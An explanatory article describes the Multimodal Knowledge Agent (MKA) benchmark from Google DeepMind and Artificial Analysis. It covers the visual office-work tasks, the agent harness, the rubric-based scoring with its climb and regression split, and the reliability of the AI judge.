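# The Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark of Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis

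## What is the MKA benchmark, and who made it?

The Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark tests how well AI systems do office work that depends on visual material such as drawings, scans, maps, charts and photographs. It has 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten sectors, including construction, healthcare and finance. In each task, the system must turn a set of files into a finished piece of work, usually a document, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs it and publishes the ranking.

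Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis announced the benchmark together on 10 November 2026. Rohan Doshi, a product manager at Google DeepMind, and Ben Caine, an engineer there, presented it on Google's blog in *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (2026). Artificial Analysis published the first ranking in *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026). Most of the detail is in a 25-page technical report of the same date, *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the tasks were created, how the scoring works and how four leading models performed.

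### How a model takes the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers, so different models' marks can be compared. It measures very little once the best models get close to full marks or the questions leak into the text that developers train their models on. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped three well-known tests from its main ranking because the top models had largely mastered them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 already scored about 97% on one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. MKA is new, and its 200 tasks are secret. Google DeepMind has released ten other tasks as examples, with their files and marking schemes, under the name MKA-Showcase.

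To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a landlord has a folder of floor plans for an old office building and wants a report on how much of the space can be rented out.

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles more than one kind of data, in this case pictures as well as text. Its output is often only text. Google's small Gemma 4 26B, for instance, takes in text, images and video and returns text, according to Artificial Analysis' data page *Gemma 4 26B A4B*. A model that returns only text can look at the landlord's plans, but it cannot directly produce a Word file with a table and a marked-up plan in it. It has to write a program that makes the file, and other software has to run that program.

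An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps, without human help along the way. A tool call is the model's request, in a set format, for outside software to do something, such as run code, load an image or search the web, and return the result. The harness is the software that gives the model the task, carries out its tool calls and stops the run at a limit. A turn is one round in which the model either replies or makes a tool call and gets the result.

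At the start of an MKA run, the agent has only the landlord's request and a list of file locations, all as text, and has not seen any of the plans. It might spend its first turn on code that converts a PDF page into an image, and its second on a call to view_image, the tool that lets the model look at an image directly. It might then crop in on the scale bar, look again, work out some areas and write the report. A careful agent also renders its own pages to check that the table fits. When it is done, it calls a tool named finish to submit the work. MKA allows 250 turns. The harness does not require the agent to look at the plans. It could use a script to extract the room labels and dimensions from the PDF and work from those. Much of what the designers wanted to know was whether an agent can succeed without looking at them.

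Models read and write in tokens, which are small chunks of text or image data. A short word is often one token. Developers charge by the token. An agent that takes a hundred turns over the floor plans reprocesses much of its history at each turn, so its token count grows quickly even if the final report is short.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, grades the finished report, called the deliverable, against a rubric, which is an expert's list of pass-or-fail checks. An average task has about 70 checks. For the landlord's report, one check might be that the lettable area of the second floor is within 2% of a stated figure, and another that the report includes a plan with the stairwells shaded. The leaderboard, a public table, ranks models by the resulting scores.

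### Who did what

The technical report has 31 authors, all at Google DeepMind. Anima Singh led the research and evaluation, Suhas Yogin the dataset and its release, and Weicheng Kuo the early design of the tasks. The team decided what a task should contain, wrote the scoring rules and set up the AI judge. In the acknowledgments, Singh and colleagues thank two of the company's own Gemini models, Argon and Carbon, as "AI co-authors, coding collaborators, and editors". The models also helped design the benchmark and analyze the results, even though Gemini 4 Carbon is one of the models being tested.

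Working professionals from 83 occupations, including architects, land surveyors, radiologists, patent attorneys and underwriters, created the tasks. Each had at least five years of experience. For every task, an expert put together the input files, did the job to produce a model answer, and wrote the rubric with a justification for each check. A second expert with the same job profile then reviewed the task for realism and accuracy. In the landlord's case, a property appraiser would have chosen the floor plans, written the report that a good appraiser would write, and listed what any other report has to get right. Another appraiser would then have reviewed all of it. Google DeepMind designed the overall framework, including which sectors to cover and how to add up the checks.

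Artificial Analysis supplies the harness, an open-source program called Stirrup. Stirrup is older than MKA, and the company also uses it for other tests. Four days before the MKA launch, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) described Stirrup as the company's "reference harness" in a test where models answer questions about scientific images. In MKA, every model gets the same instructions, tools and limits, from software that none of the ranked companies maintains. If a developer tested its own model in its own harness, it could tune the harness to the model, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much of the score was due to each.

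Artificial Analysis also runs the models on the 200 secret tasks, has the AI judge grade the deliverables and keeps the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues give results for four models in the report, while the launch article lists a dozen, including cheaper models and Chinese ones. In that article, Artificial Analysis thanked Google DeepMind for bringing the benchmark to it "exclusively". Because the tasks are secret and the benchmark has a single host, there is no second outside ranking to compare with this one.

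### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis began as a side project in 2023, while Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, was building an AI assistant for legal work. He and George Cameron, also a former consultant, opened the site to the public in January 2024, according to Podverse's notes on an interview with them. The company is now headquartered in San Francisco and, by its own count, has tested more than 500 models and more than 100 of the services that provide access to them.

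Artificial Analysis mostly publishes comparisons of how capable models are, how fast they answer and what they cost. People usually quote its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into a single number for each model. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the fifth version of the index two weeks before MKA came out. This version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and tests with secret questions or answers make up 60% of the total weight. MKA is not one of the index's nine tests, so a model's MKA score does not affect its place in the index.

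Artificial Analysis runs many tests that other organizations developed. Its *AI Model Evaluations* catalogue includes a legal test from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and OpenAI's HealthBench, on health conversations, and GDPval, on office tasks from 44 occupations. MKA is therefore not the first test it has used that was written by one of the developers being ranked.

The website is free to use, and the company sells related services such as Optima, which lets customers build their own benchmarks. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided early funding, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the podcast interview that the Podverse notes accompany, the founders said that nobody can pay for a better result.

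Artificial Analysis calls itself "the independent benchmarking company for AI", and some of its practices support that. It runs its own tests instead of copying developers' figures because, it says, developers prompt their models differently and choose flattering set-ups. The founders' example in the Podverse notes is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a general-knowledge exam with the help of an elaborate prompting scheme. The founders also have what they call a mystery shopper policy. They open accounts that don't use the company's domain, so that providers can't easily identify the tester and give it special treatment.

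Outside support for this independence is weaker than it looks. Shawn Wang, who hosts the Latent Space podcast as swyx, is listed as a backer of Artificial Analysis. Andrew Ng is also an investor, which The Batch disclosed in the same article that called the company an "independent AI testing authority". The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* also treated the company's results as independent evidence, and mentioned that Google had given the company early access to the model in question, Gemini 3 Pro. Early access lets a testing firm publish results on launch day and doesn't show that anyone skewed a score, but it does mean that the firm depends on the goodwill of the companies it ranks.

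For MKA, the more important limit is that the tasks, rubrics and scoring formula came from Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells one of the models being tested. Artificial Analysis can vouch that every model ran under the same conditions and had the same judge, but running the test fairly cannot correct any bias there may be in the materials it was given.

### Why Google DeepMind built it

The designers argue that much professional work is visual and that existing tests barely cover this part of it. "Most knowledge work benchmarks can be solved with text alone", Doshi and Caine wrote in the blog post, as quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*. Singh and colleagues argue that because developers have trained today's agents heavily on programming, an agent given a folder of files tends to convert everything to plain text first, even when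 its underlying model is good at reading pictures. Converting a floor plan this way keeps the room names and dimensions but loses the walls, so the agent can't tell which dimension belongs to which room. They argue that such an agent can still do well on earlier tests of office work because a script can extract most of what matters from the files, and they support this claim with an experiment on GDPval. Tests that depend on pictures have mostly required only a short answer to a question about a preselected image, with no tools and no finished work to produce. MKA combines office work with reading images by requiring the agent to find the right drawing among several files, read it, combine it with information from the other files, and produce something a client could open.

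At launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, about 57%, on the harder checks, which are those that an earlier group of models did not reliably pass. Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came next, but Singh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three.

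## What do the tasks ask an agent to do?

Every MKA task gives the agent one written prompt and a folder of 2 to 45 files, none of which contains the whole answer. The prompt describes a situation at work, lists the requirements and names the kind of file to hand in.

### The jobs behind the tasks

The ten sectors are construction, engineering, healthcare, science, finance, education, general business, software and data, logistics and mapping, and law and government. Many of the 83 occupations clearly involve images. Radiologists read scans, land surveyors read maps, and electrical engineers read circuit diagrams. Others are less obviously visual, such as tax preparers, immigration attorneys, school psychologists and customer support specialists. Their visual material is more likely to be a chart, a scanned form or a page whose layout conveys part of the meaning.

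The team looked for occupations "where day-to-day work is inherently visual", in the words of Doshi and Caine, as quoted by Rijo. MKA therefore samples the more visual kinds of office work, and a model's score on it could be quite different from its score on a random week of office jobs. The team also chose to include 20 tasks per sector, so construction counts for as much as finance, however many people work in each.

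The 200 tasks cover 83 occupations, so each occupation has only between two and three tasks on average. Healthcare as a whole has 20 tasks, but a hospital would learn very little from them about how well a model handles radiology reports.

### The files that go in

The 200 tasks come with 1,459 input files, an average of 7.3 per task. Half of the tasks have six files or fewer, and a few large folders pull the average up.

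| Type of input | Files | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF documents | 628 | 43.0% | floor plans, piping diagrams, leases, company filings |
| Images and scans | 334 | 22.9% | circuit drawings, CT scans, route maps, handwritten forms |
| Spreadsheets | 159 | 10.9% | financial models, insurance claims registers, parts lists |
| Word documents | 149 | 10.2% | purchase agreements, witness statements, report templates |
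| Map data, plain text and JSON | 88 | 6.0% | municipal boundaries, email threads, mapping specifications |
| Slide decks | 51 | 3.5% | board briefings, presentation templates |
| CSV and TSV tables | 50 | 3.4% | equipment logs, interest-rate series, fleet schedules |

These formats are a poor guide to how much an agent has to look at. A PDF can hold an architect's drawing, which makes little sense as text, or a lease that a script can extract word for word. The image category includes digital elevation models, which are grids of height measurements saved in an image format, and code can read the heights far more exactly than anyone could by eye. So the visual share of the material could be higher or lower than 22.9%. About one file in seven is a spreadsheet or a plain data table, where code is clearly the right tool.

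Some of the files are logos, slide templates and formatting instructions. They contain no evidence and are included because the finished product has to follow a house style.

Artificial Analysis says the visual files are "genuinely required" for the tasks, rather than extra context. The claim is about how the experts designed the tasks, and an agent may still complete a task without using a picture that the expert thought essential.

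### The work that comes out

In 176 of the 200 tasks (88%), the agent has to create or modify a file. In the other 24 it can answer in its final message. Singh and colleagues sort the tasks by their main deliverable:

| Main deliverable | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PDF report | 45 | 22.5% |
| Word document | 42 | 21.0% |
| Slide deck | 34 | 17.0% |
| Spreadsheet | 32 | 16.0% |
| Text report | 30 | 15.0% |
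| Image or chart | 9 | 4.5% |
| Interactive web page | 8 | 4.0% |

Of the 30 text reports, 24 are answers given in a message and six are plain-text files. PDF reports, Word documents and slide decks make up 121 tasks, about three in five. For these, the agent writes code to lay out pages that it can't see as it writes, so a careful agent looks at the finished pages before it submits.

The tasks also vary in how much an agent must get right, with rubrics ranging from 20 to 150 checks.

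### One task in detail: solar panels in Nottingham

The 200 scored tasks are secret, so the best evidence of what they are like is the ten public tasks in MKA-Showcase, one per sector.

In the logistics and mapping example, the agent takes the part of a GIS analyst, a specialist in the software that stores and combines geographic data. The job is a rooftop solar assessment for a city, and it ends with a ranking of the five best council buildings. The folder holds nine files:

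- a reference map with no labels, as a JPEG image
- map layers with administrative areas, building outlines and heritage data, in GeoJSON, a text format that stores shapes as lists of coordinates
- grids of ground and roof heights and of incoming sunlight, as TIFF files
- the council's register of its property, as an Excel workbook
- the screening rules, as plain text

An agent could go through them in the following order.

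**Find the city.** The map in the prompt doesn't name the city, so the agent has to open the image and recognize Nottingham, perhaps from its outline or the course of the river. It can search the web for other maps to compare. This step is meant to require sight, but an agent might be able to do it without opening the image. The other map files contain coordinates, and if they cover only Nottingham and its surroundings, a short script could use them to look up the location. The report would be just as good, and the AI judge couldn't detect the shortcut because it receives only the agent's files and final message.

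Once the agent knows the city, it can cut the data down to the study area by picking out the matching boundary and keeping only the buildings inside it. This step is pure computation, because the shapes are lists of coordinates and standard software can test whether one lies within another.

**Match the buildings to the register.** The agent now needs to know which outlines belong to council property and which of those have heritage protection. Code can do this too, by comparing coordinates, addresses or reference numbers, but mistakes are easy to make. Map files often use different coordinate systems, and a careless conversion can shift a whole layer by a hundred meters. The script may then assign roofs to the wrong buildings without raising an error. An analyst would probably draw the layers on top of each other and spot a shift of that size within seconds.

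The agent measures the roofs using a height grid and a sunlight grid. The height data come from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, usually from an aircraft. The grid has one height per square meter, so a roof of 400 square meters has about 400 heights. The software calculates slope from the difference in height between neighboring cells. A rise of half a meter over one meter of horizontal distance is a slope of about 27 degrees. For sunlight, the software averages the cells inside each building's outline. Looking at a picture of either grid would give a rougher answer.

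The screening rules are in a text file. The agent has to read them carefully, turn them into conditions in code, drop the buildings that fail and rank the rest. This step doesn't require any images.

**Write the report.** The agent produces a Word document that alternates maps with text and includes a ranked table of the top five buildings. It can draw the maps and build the table with code, but it must again check by eye whether the legend hides one of the five buildings or two labels overlap. The rubric for the whole task has 62 checks.

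So sight matters most at the start and at the end, and most of the work in between is ordinary programming. But the later steps depend heavily on the first. An agent that mistakes Nottingham for another city could do every later calculation correctly and still recommend the wrong buildings, or find no matches in the register. In 190 of the 200 secret tasks, the experts also marked some checks as depending on earlier ones, and these dependent checks make up 29.5% of all the checks in the benchmark.

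### Two tasks that need other kinds of reading

The business example relies much more heavily on reading images. A workforce planning analyst has to review a year of staffing from six files, two of which are alluvial charts of voluntary and involuntary leave, quarter by quarter. An alluvial chart shows movement between groups as bands, with wider bands for larger flows. The agent has to follow the flows among 15 departments in both charts and work out which departments feed each one most and least often. There are up to 210 directed pairs of departments, and the bands cross. A script could try to measure the bands by counting pixels of each color, but it would have to handle the places where one band covers another. The agent can then compute the rest by combining the flows with a table of headcounts, settling ties by the rules in a PDF and sorting. It puts the result in a two-sheet workbook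 with the company's template and logo. The task's rubric has 90 checks, more than the solar task's, although its folder is smaller.

In the engineering example, the agent has to make a six-slide lab presentation on a mechanical system with backlash, the free play between parts such as gear teeth. It gets eight files, including a schematic with the dimensions of the gap, a flowchart and a reference paper on the solution method, a slide template, and instructions for the presentation. The visual part of the task is reading the schematic and following the flowchart's arrows.

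The mathematics is harder than in the other two examples. In a simple textbook model of a gap with a stop on each side, no force acts on a part at position x while x is between −b and b. Above b, the force is proportional to x − b, and below −b, it is proportional to x + b. The equation of motion therefore changes each time the part touches or leaves a stop. The agent has to find a motion that repeats, with the same position and velocity at the end of a cycle as at the start. The reference paper uses multiple shooting, a method that divides the cycle into short pieces, guesses the starting state of each, computes each piece forward and corrects the guesses until the pieces join up. The slides then show the motion as phase portraits, which plot velocity against position, so a repeating motion appears as a closed loop. The agent can do all of this with code, but it has to get b from the gap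 on the drawing. If it misreads the gap, the code can still produce a closed loop, but the loop will describe a different machine. The rubric has 54 checks.

In all three examples, the agent has to switch between looking and computing, and a mistake in looking can go unnoticed because the calculations that follow are correct. The examples differ a lot in how much looking they need, so the 200 tasks should not be treated as equally hard vision problems.

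### Three to eight hours of what?

According to Rijo's account of the Google blog post, each task reflects a project that takes an experienced professional three to eight hours. Singh and colleagues instead give that range as the total time an expert spent on each task, covering assembling the input files, doing the work and writing the rubric with a justification for each check.

The second version is more reliable because it is more specific and comes from the people who ran the project. It implies that the work itself took less than three to eight hours, possibly much less. Even at one minute per check, including its justification, writing the rubric's 70 or so checks would take more than an hour, and finding or preparing seven realistic files would add to that.

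The figure of three to eight hours is not a good estimate of how long the tasks would take someone else, because the experts had picked the files themselves and knew where everything was. Someone opening the folder for the first time would need longer, and Singh and colleagues report no trial in which professionals did the tasks without knowing the files. A speed-up calculated from that figure therefore compares the agent with experts who already knew the material.

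### What the tasks leave out

The largest omission is that an MKA agent can't ask questions. A GIS analyst given the Nottingham job would probably ask the council a few things first, such as whether a leased building counts as council-owned. If the model replies with a question and no tool call, the harness prompts it to continue, so the agent has to settle every ambiguity by itself. This makes the test easier to repeat, but it doesn't test whether the agent knows when to ask.

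The agent gets one prompt, and the instructions don't change after that. No client responds to the first draft by asking for a shorter version or adding new information. The input files do include emails and correspondence logs, so an agent may have to work out what people agreed earlier, but it doesn't take part in those exchanges.

Singh and colleagues list no audio or video formats among the inputs, and none of the main deliverables is a recording or a film, so "multimodal" in the benchmark's name means text, data and still images. One of the secret tasks, for example, includes photographs from a site inspection in a PDF.

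The agent also doesn't use the software that many of these professionals work in all day. An engineer would normally open a drawing in a design program and click around in it, but the agent works through code and an image viewer. The designers chose this setup to separate understanding of the material from skill with a mouse.

Finally, the expert who wrote the task has already gathered the files, choosing them with a solution in mind. The folder may contain distractions, but what the agent needs is either there or on the web. In a real office, a fair part of the job can be discovering that the latest floor plan is missing and working out who has it.

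## How is a finished piece of work turned into a score?

The AI judge marks each check in a task's rubric as passed or failed, with no partial credit. A task's score is the weighted average of those marks, and a model's score is the average over all 200 tasks. The leaderboard's main score, Climb-WSR, excludes 45% of the checks because a group of earlier models reliably passed them.

### What is in a rubric

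The 200 rubrics contain 14,284 checks, an average of 71.4 per task. Tasks that require a file average about 74 checks, and tasks that the agent can answer in a message average about 52. Each check states the value, tolerance or property that the deliverable must have, so the judge can apply it without redoing the work or seeing the input files.

The expert gave each check a weight from 1 to 5. Singh and colleagues publish the share of checks at each weight, and the last column below follows from it:

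| Weight | Share of checks | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 30% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 33% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 9% |

The average weight is 2.6, so an average task has a total weight of about 187. Failing one check of weight 5 therefore lowers the score on such a task by less than three points out of 100. A wrong total for the whole building would lose no more than that unless it also made other checks fail, though an appraiser may feel that it ruins the landlord's report.

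The experts also labeled 13,497 of the checks (94.5%) as primary objectives and 787 as secondary. The dependencies they marked let a reader trace a conclusion back to the readings and calculations it is based on. Neither the labels nor the dependencies affect the score. Each check, except for 55 in one task, has a justification that gives the place in the input files where the right answer comes from and, where necessary, how to derive it. People can use these justifications to settle disputes about a check, but outsiders can do so only for the ten public tasks.

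Rijo reports that Doshi and Caine wrote in Google's blog post that the checks are weighted 75% on factual accuracy and 25% on visual design. Singh and colleagues don't mention this split. Their formula has no separate terms for accuracy and design, and they don't describe any label that distinguishes the two kinds of check. The two accounts are compatible if the blog post's percentages are the approximate totals of the experts' weights for each kind of check. Anyone could test this by sorting the checks in the ten public rubrics by hand.

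Accuracy probably makes up more than 75% of the headline score, even if the 75/25 figure is right for the full rubrics. Climb-WSR leaves out checks that current models pass routinely, and Singh and colleagues give basic formatting as their example of these.

### From checks to a percentage

The basic measure is the weighted satisfaction rate, or WSR. For task *i*, it is

$$\mathrm{WSR}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

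where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of check *j*, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the deliverable passes the check and 0 if it fails. In words, it is the weight of the checks passed divided by the weight of all the checks.

MKA has three versions of this measure. Overall WSR uses every check. Regression-WSR uses only the checks that the earlier models passed reliably, and Climb-WSR uses the rest.

Suppose the rubric for the landlord's report had just six checks. The agent has put one wall on the second floor in the wrong place, so the area it reports for that floor is 5% too large. Everything else in the report is right.

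| Invented check | Weight | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is a PDF | 1 | regression | pass |
| It gives the building's address | 2 | regression | pass |
| The ground floor's lettable area is within 2% of the stated figure | 3 | regression | pass |
| The second floor's lettable area is within 2% of the stated figure | 4 | climb | fail |
| A plan shows the stairwells shaded | 3 | climb | pass |
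| The report names the second floor as the one with the most space to let | 5 | climb | pass |

The weights add up to 18, and the agent passed checks worth 14, so Overall WSR is 14/18, or 77.8%. The climb checks are worth 12, and the agent earned 8, so Climb-WSR is 8/12, or 66.7%. Regression-WSR is 6/6, or 100%.

A model's score is the plain average of its task scores, so every task counts equally regardless of rubric length. If all checks within each rubric had equal weight, one check in a rubric of 20 would move the final score 7.5 times as much as one in a rubric of 150. The imbalance can be greater on Climb-WSR, where tasks have 39 climb checks on average, but a task with only three would count as much as one with a hundred.

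A run that produces no output scores zero on every check, even if the model refused the task on safety grounds. If a run reaches the turn limit or the eight-hour time limit, the judge grades whatever files exist by then. Google DeepMind repeats a run only if a temporary fault in the infrastructure or the model's service caused it to fail.

Giving a refusal zero makes sense from the user's side, since the user gets nothing. But the benchmark includes clinical and chemical tasks, which a model may refuse out of caution, so the score reflects caution as well as ability. A model that averages 57% loses about 0.3 points for each task it refuses. Five refusals would lower its average by 1.4 points, roughly the gap between second and third place in Singh and colleagues' results. They don't report how many zeros each model received.

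### The climb and regression split

The experts wrote checks for everything a task requires, so many of the checks are easy. To separate these out, Singh and colleagues ran a fixed panel of four earlier models three times each. The panel was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A check is a regression check if all four models passed it in at least two of their three runs. Every other check is a climb check. There are 6,396 regression checks across 180 tasks and 7,888 climb checks across all 200. The split is now frozen, so it is the same for every model.

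Artificial Analysis describes the climb checks as "harder checks designed to separate strong models". That is a little misleading, because the experts didn't write them as a harder set. The checks were sorted afterwards based on the panel's results, and a check is classed as climb if even one of the four models was unreliable on it. Many climb checks are surely hard, but others may be simple requirements that one model happened to miss twice.

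A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. If each panel model passes a check 90% of the time and runs are independent, a given model has a 97.2% chance of passing at least two of three runs. The chance that all four models do so is 0.972⁴, or about 89%, so about 11% of such checks would count as climb checks. For checks that each model passes 80% of the time, the share is about 36%.

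Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can also turn an easy check into a climb check. The two-of-three rule protects well against random mistakes but not against a mistake that the judge repeats. If the judge always rejects a correct answer because its wording differs from the rubric's, the check becomes a climb check, and later models will keep losing points on it for the same reason.

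The rule has an exception for tasks that consistently exceeded the panel models' context, which is the amount of text and image data a model can take in at once. Singh and colleagues labeled every check in those tasks as climb, which accounts for at least some of the 20 tasks that have no regression checks. In such a task, even a check on the file format counts toward the headline score. A newer model with enough context to finish the task can earn these easy points, so part of its gain over the panel may have little to do with understanding the drawings.

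Climb-WSR spreads the models out more than Overall WSR does. Among the four that Singh and colleagues tested, the best and worst are 6.3 points apart on Climb-WSR and 3.9 points apart on Overall WSR, which makes the Climb-WSR gap 1.6 times as large. But the margins of error are also about 1.5 times as wide on Climb-WSR, because removing regression checks that nearly every model passes magnifies both the differences and the noise. The larger gaps are therefore not much easier to tell from chance.

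### A handicap for the panel models

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both appear on the public leaderboard, helped define the split. This should put them at a disadvantage on Climb-WSR. The effect follows from Singh and colleagues' rule, though they don't discuss it.

Any check that a panel model failed in at least two of its three runs is by definition a climb check, so all of that model's reliable failures count in the headline score. A model outside the panel will fail some regression checks, and those failures don't lower its Climb-WSR.

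A panel model's handicap comes from the checks that it alone failed among the panel. A check that another panel model also failed would have been a climb check anyway. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally weighted checks, 45 regression and 55 climb, and two models pass all 45 regression checks. One is a panel model that passes 25 of the climb checks, and its failures include four checks that the other three panel models passed reliably. The other is an outside model that passes 30 of the climb checks, including those four. The panel model's Climb-WSR is 45%, and the outside model's is 55%.

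If the first model had not been on the panel, those four checks would have been regression checks. That model would then have passed 25 of 51 climb checks (49%), and the outside model 26 of 51 (51%). The gap would shrink from nine points to two, although neither model's work had changed. Their Overall WSR scores would stay at 70% and 75%, because Overall WSR doesn't depend on how the checks are split between climb and regression. This makes it the fairer measure for comparing a panel model with any other model.

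These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. If Artificial Analysis scored the panel models on new runs, those models will have passed some checks they failed before and failed some they passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also narrowly led the law and government tasks and tied for first in finance, despite the handicap. Google DeepMind could measure the handicap by redoing the split with each panel model removed in turn.

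Models that fail in the same places as the panel share part of the handicap. Models from the same developers as the panel's are the most likely to do so. That includes all four models in the technical report, since Google has two models on the panel and Anthropic and OpenAI each have at least one. Singh and colleagues list this among the limitations and note that the split reflects what the panel can already do, but they don't work out which models it favors.

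The choice of panel models could help or hurt Gemini 4 Carbon. If Carbon has inherited the weaknesses of the two Flash models, the climb checks test an unusually large number of its weaknesses, which puts it at a disadvantage. But developers also study their previous models' failures and try to fix them. If Google did that well, the climb checks include an unusually large number of problems that Carbon has just learned to solve. Determining which is the case would require a breakdown of which panel model failed which check. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has a model on the leaderboard but none on the panel, so its models' particular weaknesses are more likely to be hidden among the regression checks.

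### Right answers built on wrong readings

In the landlord's report, the agent got the second floor's area wrong but still earned full credit for naming that floor as the one with the most space to let. A real rubric would probably list the area as a prerequisite for that conclusion, but the judge marks each check independently, so getting the area wrong would not reduce the credit for the conclusion.

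The alternative is gated scoring, in which a check earns credit only if its prerequisites also pass. The agent would then lose the five points for the conclusion. Its Overall WSR would fall from 78% to 50%, and its Climb-WSR from 67% to 25%.

Whether the agent deserves those points depends on how it reached the conclusion. If the second floor is far larger than the others, a 5% error in its area doesn't change the conclusion, and a human reviewer would accept the conclusion while correcting the figure. The present scoring gives the same points to an agent that guessed correctly. This problem is probably small for conclusions that are exact numbers, because a misread dimension usually carries through the calculation and makes the final figure wrong. It is more serious for conclusions with few possible answers, such as whether a design complies with a rule or which of five buildings ranks first.

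Singh and colleagues do not gate because one missed check, or one wrong verdict by the judge, would wipe out the credit for everything that depends on it. Their data support this. The judge wrongly failed 2.1% of the checks that human experts had passed. If those errors were independent, a correct conclusion with three correct prerequisites would lose its credit under gating about 6% of the time because of the judge's mistakes on the prerequisites alone.

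Other tests on the same website let one failure override the rest. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to any solution that fails a blocking check. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on workflows across business software, gives zero if the agent breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Otherwise, the score is the percentage of objectives completed. Both rules apply to a chosen set of serious failures, which is milder than gating every dependent check. MKA could apply a similar rule to its checks of weight 5.

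The dependency links would be useful even if the headline score stayed the same. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) argues that tests of agents should produce diagnostic results as well as an average. With the links, Google DeepMind could count how often an agent misreads a drawing and how often it reads the drawing correctly but reasons badly from it. Singh and colleagues kept the links for this kind of analysis and for optional gated scoring, but they have not published results from either.

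### Why there is no count of perfect deliverables

Singh and colleagues don't report the all-pass rate, the share of tasks in which the deliverable passes every check. They consider it brittle and too variable when a task has more than 70 checks.

Arithmetic supports the case against scoring by all-pass rate, the share of deliverables that pass every check. If an agent had a 99% chance of passing each of 71 checks, independently, it would pass all of them only 49% of the time. At 95% per check, it would do so less than 3% of the time. The judge's errors would lower the rate further. With a false-fail rate of 2.1% and independent errors, even a flawless deliverable would pass all 71 checks only about 22% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because errors probably cluster in a few badly worded checks, but an all-pass rate from this judge would still depend heavily on the judge's errors.

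Artificial Analysis uses all-pass scoring in other tests, where conditions suit it better. GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of long professional documents, has about 13 checks per task. With the same judging error, a flawless answer would pass all 13 about 76% of the time. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, uses three judges. A task's score is the share of judges who pass the answer on every check, so one judge's mistake removes a third of the credit. Any material hallucination, meaning an invented fact that matters to the work, reduces the score to zero.

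Surge AI's *DAYJOB* takes a middle way with its 50 professional tax assignments, counting an attempt as a success if it scores at least 95% on the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeds in 10.8% of attempts. In an MKA task with 71 equally weighted checks, a 95% threshold would allow up to three failed checks. The judge would wrongly fail an average of one or two checks in a flawless deliverable, so about 93% of flawless deliverables would pass.

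Singh and colleagues therefore have a good reason to avoid the all-pass rate, but that reason doesn't rule out reporting the share of tasks that score above a threshold, such as 95%. An agent could average 75% by completing three quarters of every task, or by completing 150 tasks perfectly and handing in nothing for the other 50. The share of tasks above 95% would be zero in the first case and 75% in the second.

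## Can an AI judge be trusted to grade the work?

An AI judge can mostly be trusted to grade checks that state a definite right answer. When Singh and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-6 Luna, with human experts, it gave the wrong verdict on about one check in 26. Errors at that rate would hardly affect the ranking if they were spread evenly across the models, but Singh and colleagues don't show that they are, and GPT-6 Luna is itself on the leaderboard, along with three other models from the same company.

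### How the judge grades a deliverable

The judge is also an agent, and it runs in Stirrup like the models it grades. Artificial Analysis runs it at medium effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Grading the landlord's report would go roughly like this:

1. The harness starts a fresh container, which is an isolated computing environment, and copies in the report and the agent's final message. It leaves out the floor plans.
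2. The judge gets the landlord's original request and the rubric, including the weight of each check. It can run code and view images, but it can't search the web.
3. It turns the report's pages into images and looks at them one at a time, for instance to see whether the plan really has shaded stairwells.
4. For anything a page image doesn't show, such as a spreadsheet formula or a heading style, it runs code that reads the inside of the file.
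5. For every check, it writes down a reason, then decides pass or fail and lists the files it relied on. It submits all the verdicts together.

The judge isn't given the floor plans, which removes the risk of misreading them but also means it can't catch a mistake that the rubric doesn't cover. If the agent's report includes a nonexistent fire exit on the third floor and no check mentions fire exits, the agent loses no points.

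Much of the judge's prompt, which Singh and colleagues publish in full, covers technical problems that make good work look incomplete. If the agent's code writes a spreadsheet, a total may exist only as a formula because no program has calculated the result yet. A common Python library then returns nothing for that cell, and the cell may also look blank on the rendered page. The judge could wrongly conclude that the total area is missing, so the prompt requires it to read the formula or work out the value first. In Word files, the usual way of extracting paragraphs skips text in tables, headers and text boxes, so a script could find no areas in the landlord's document when they are all in a table.

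Nearly all of these warnings are against failing good work. The prompt even tells the judge to treat a Word document that comes out one page too long as a borderline pass, because the judge's conversion software may lay out more pages than Word does. The prompt includes much less about passing bad work, which may be one reason the judge turned out slightly lenient.

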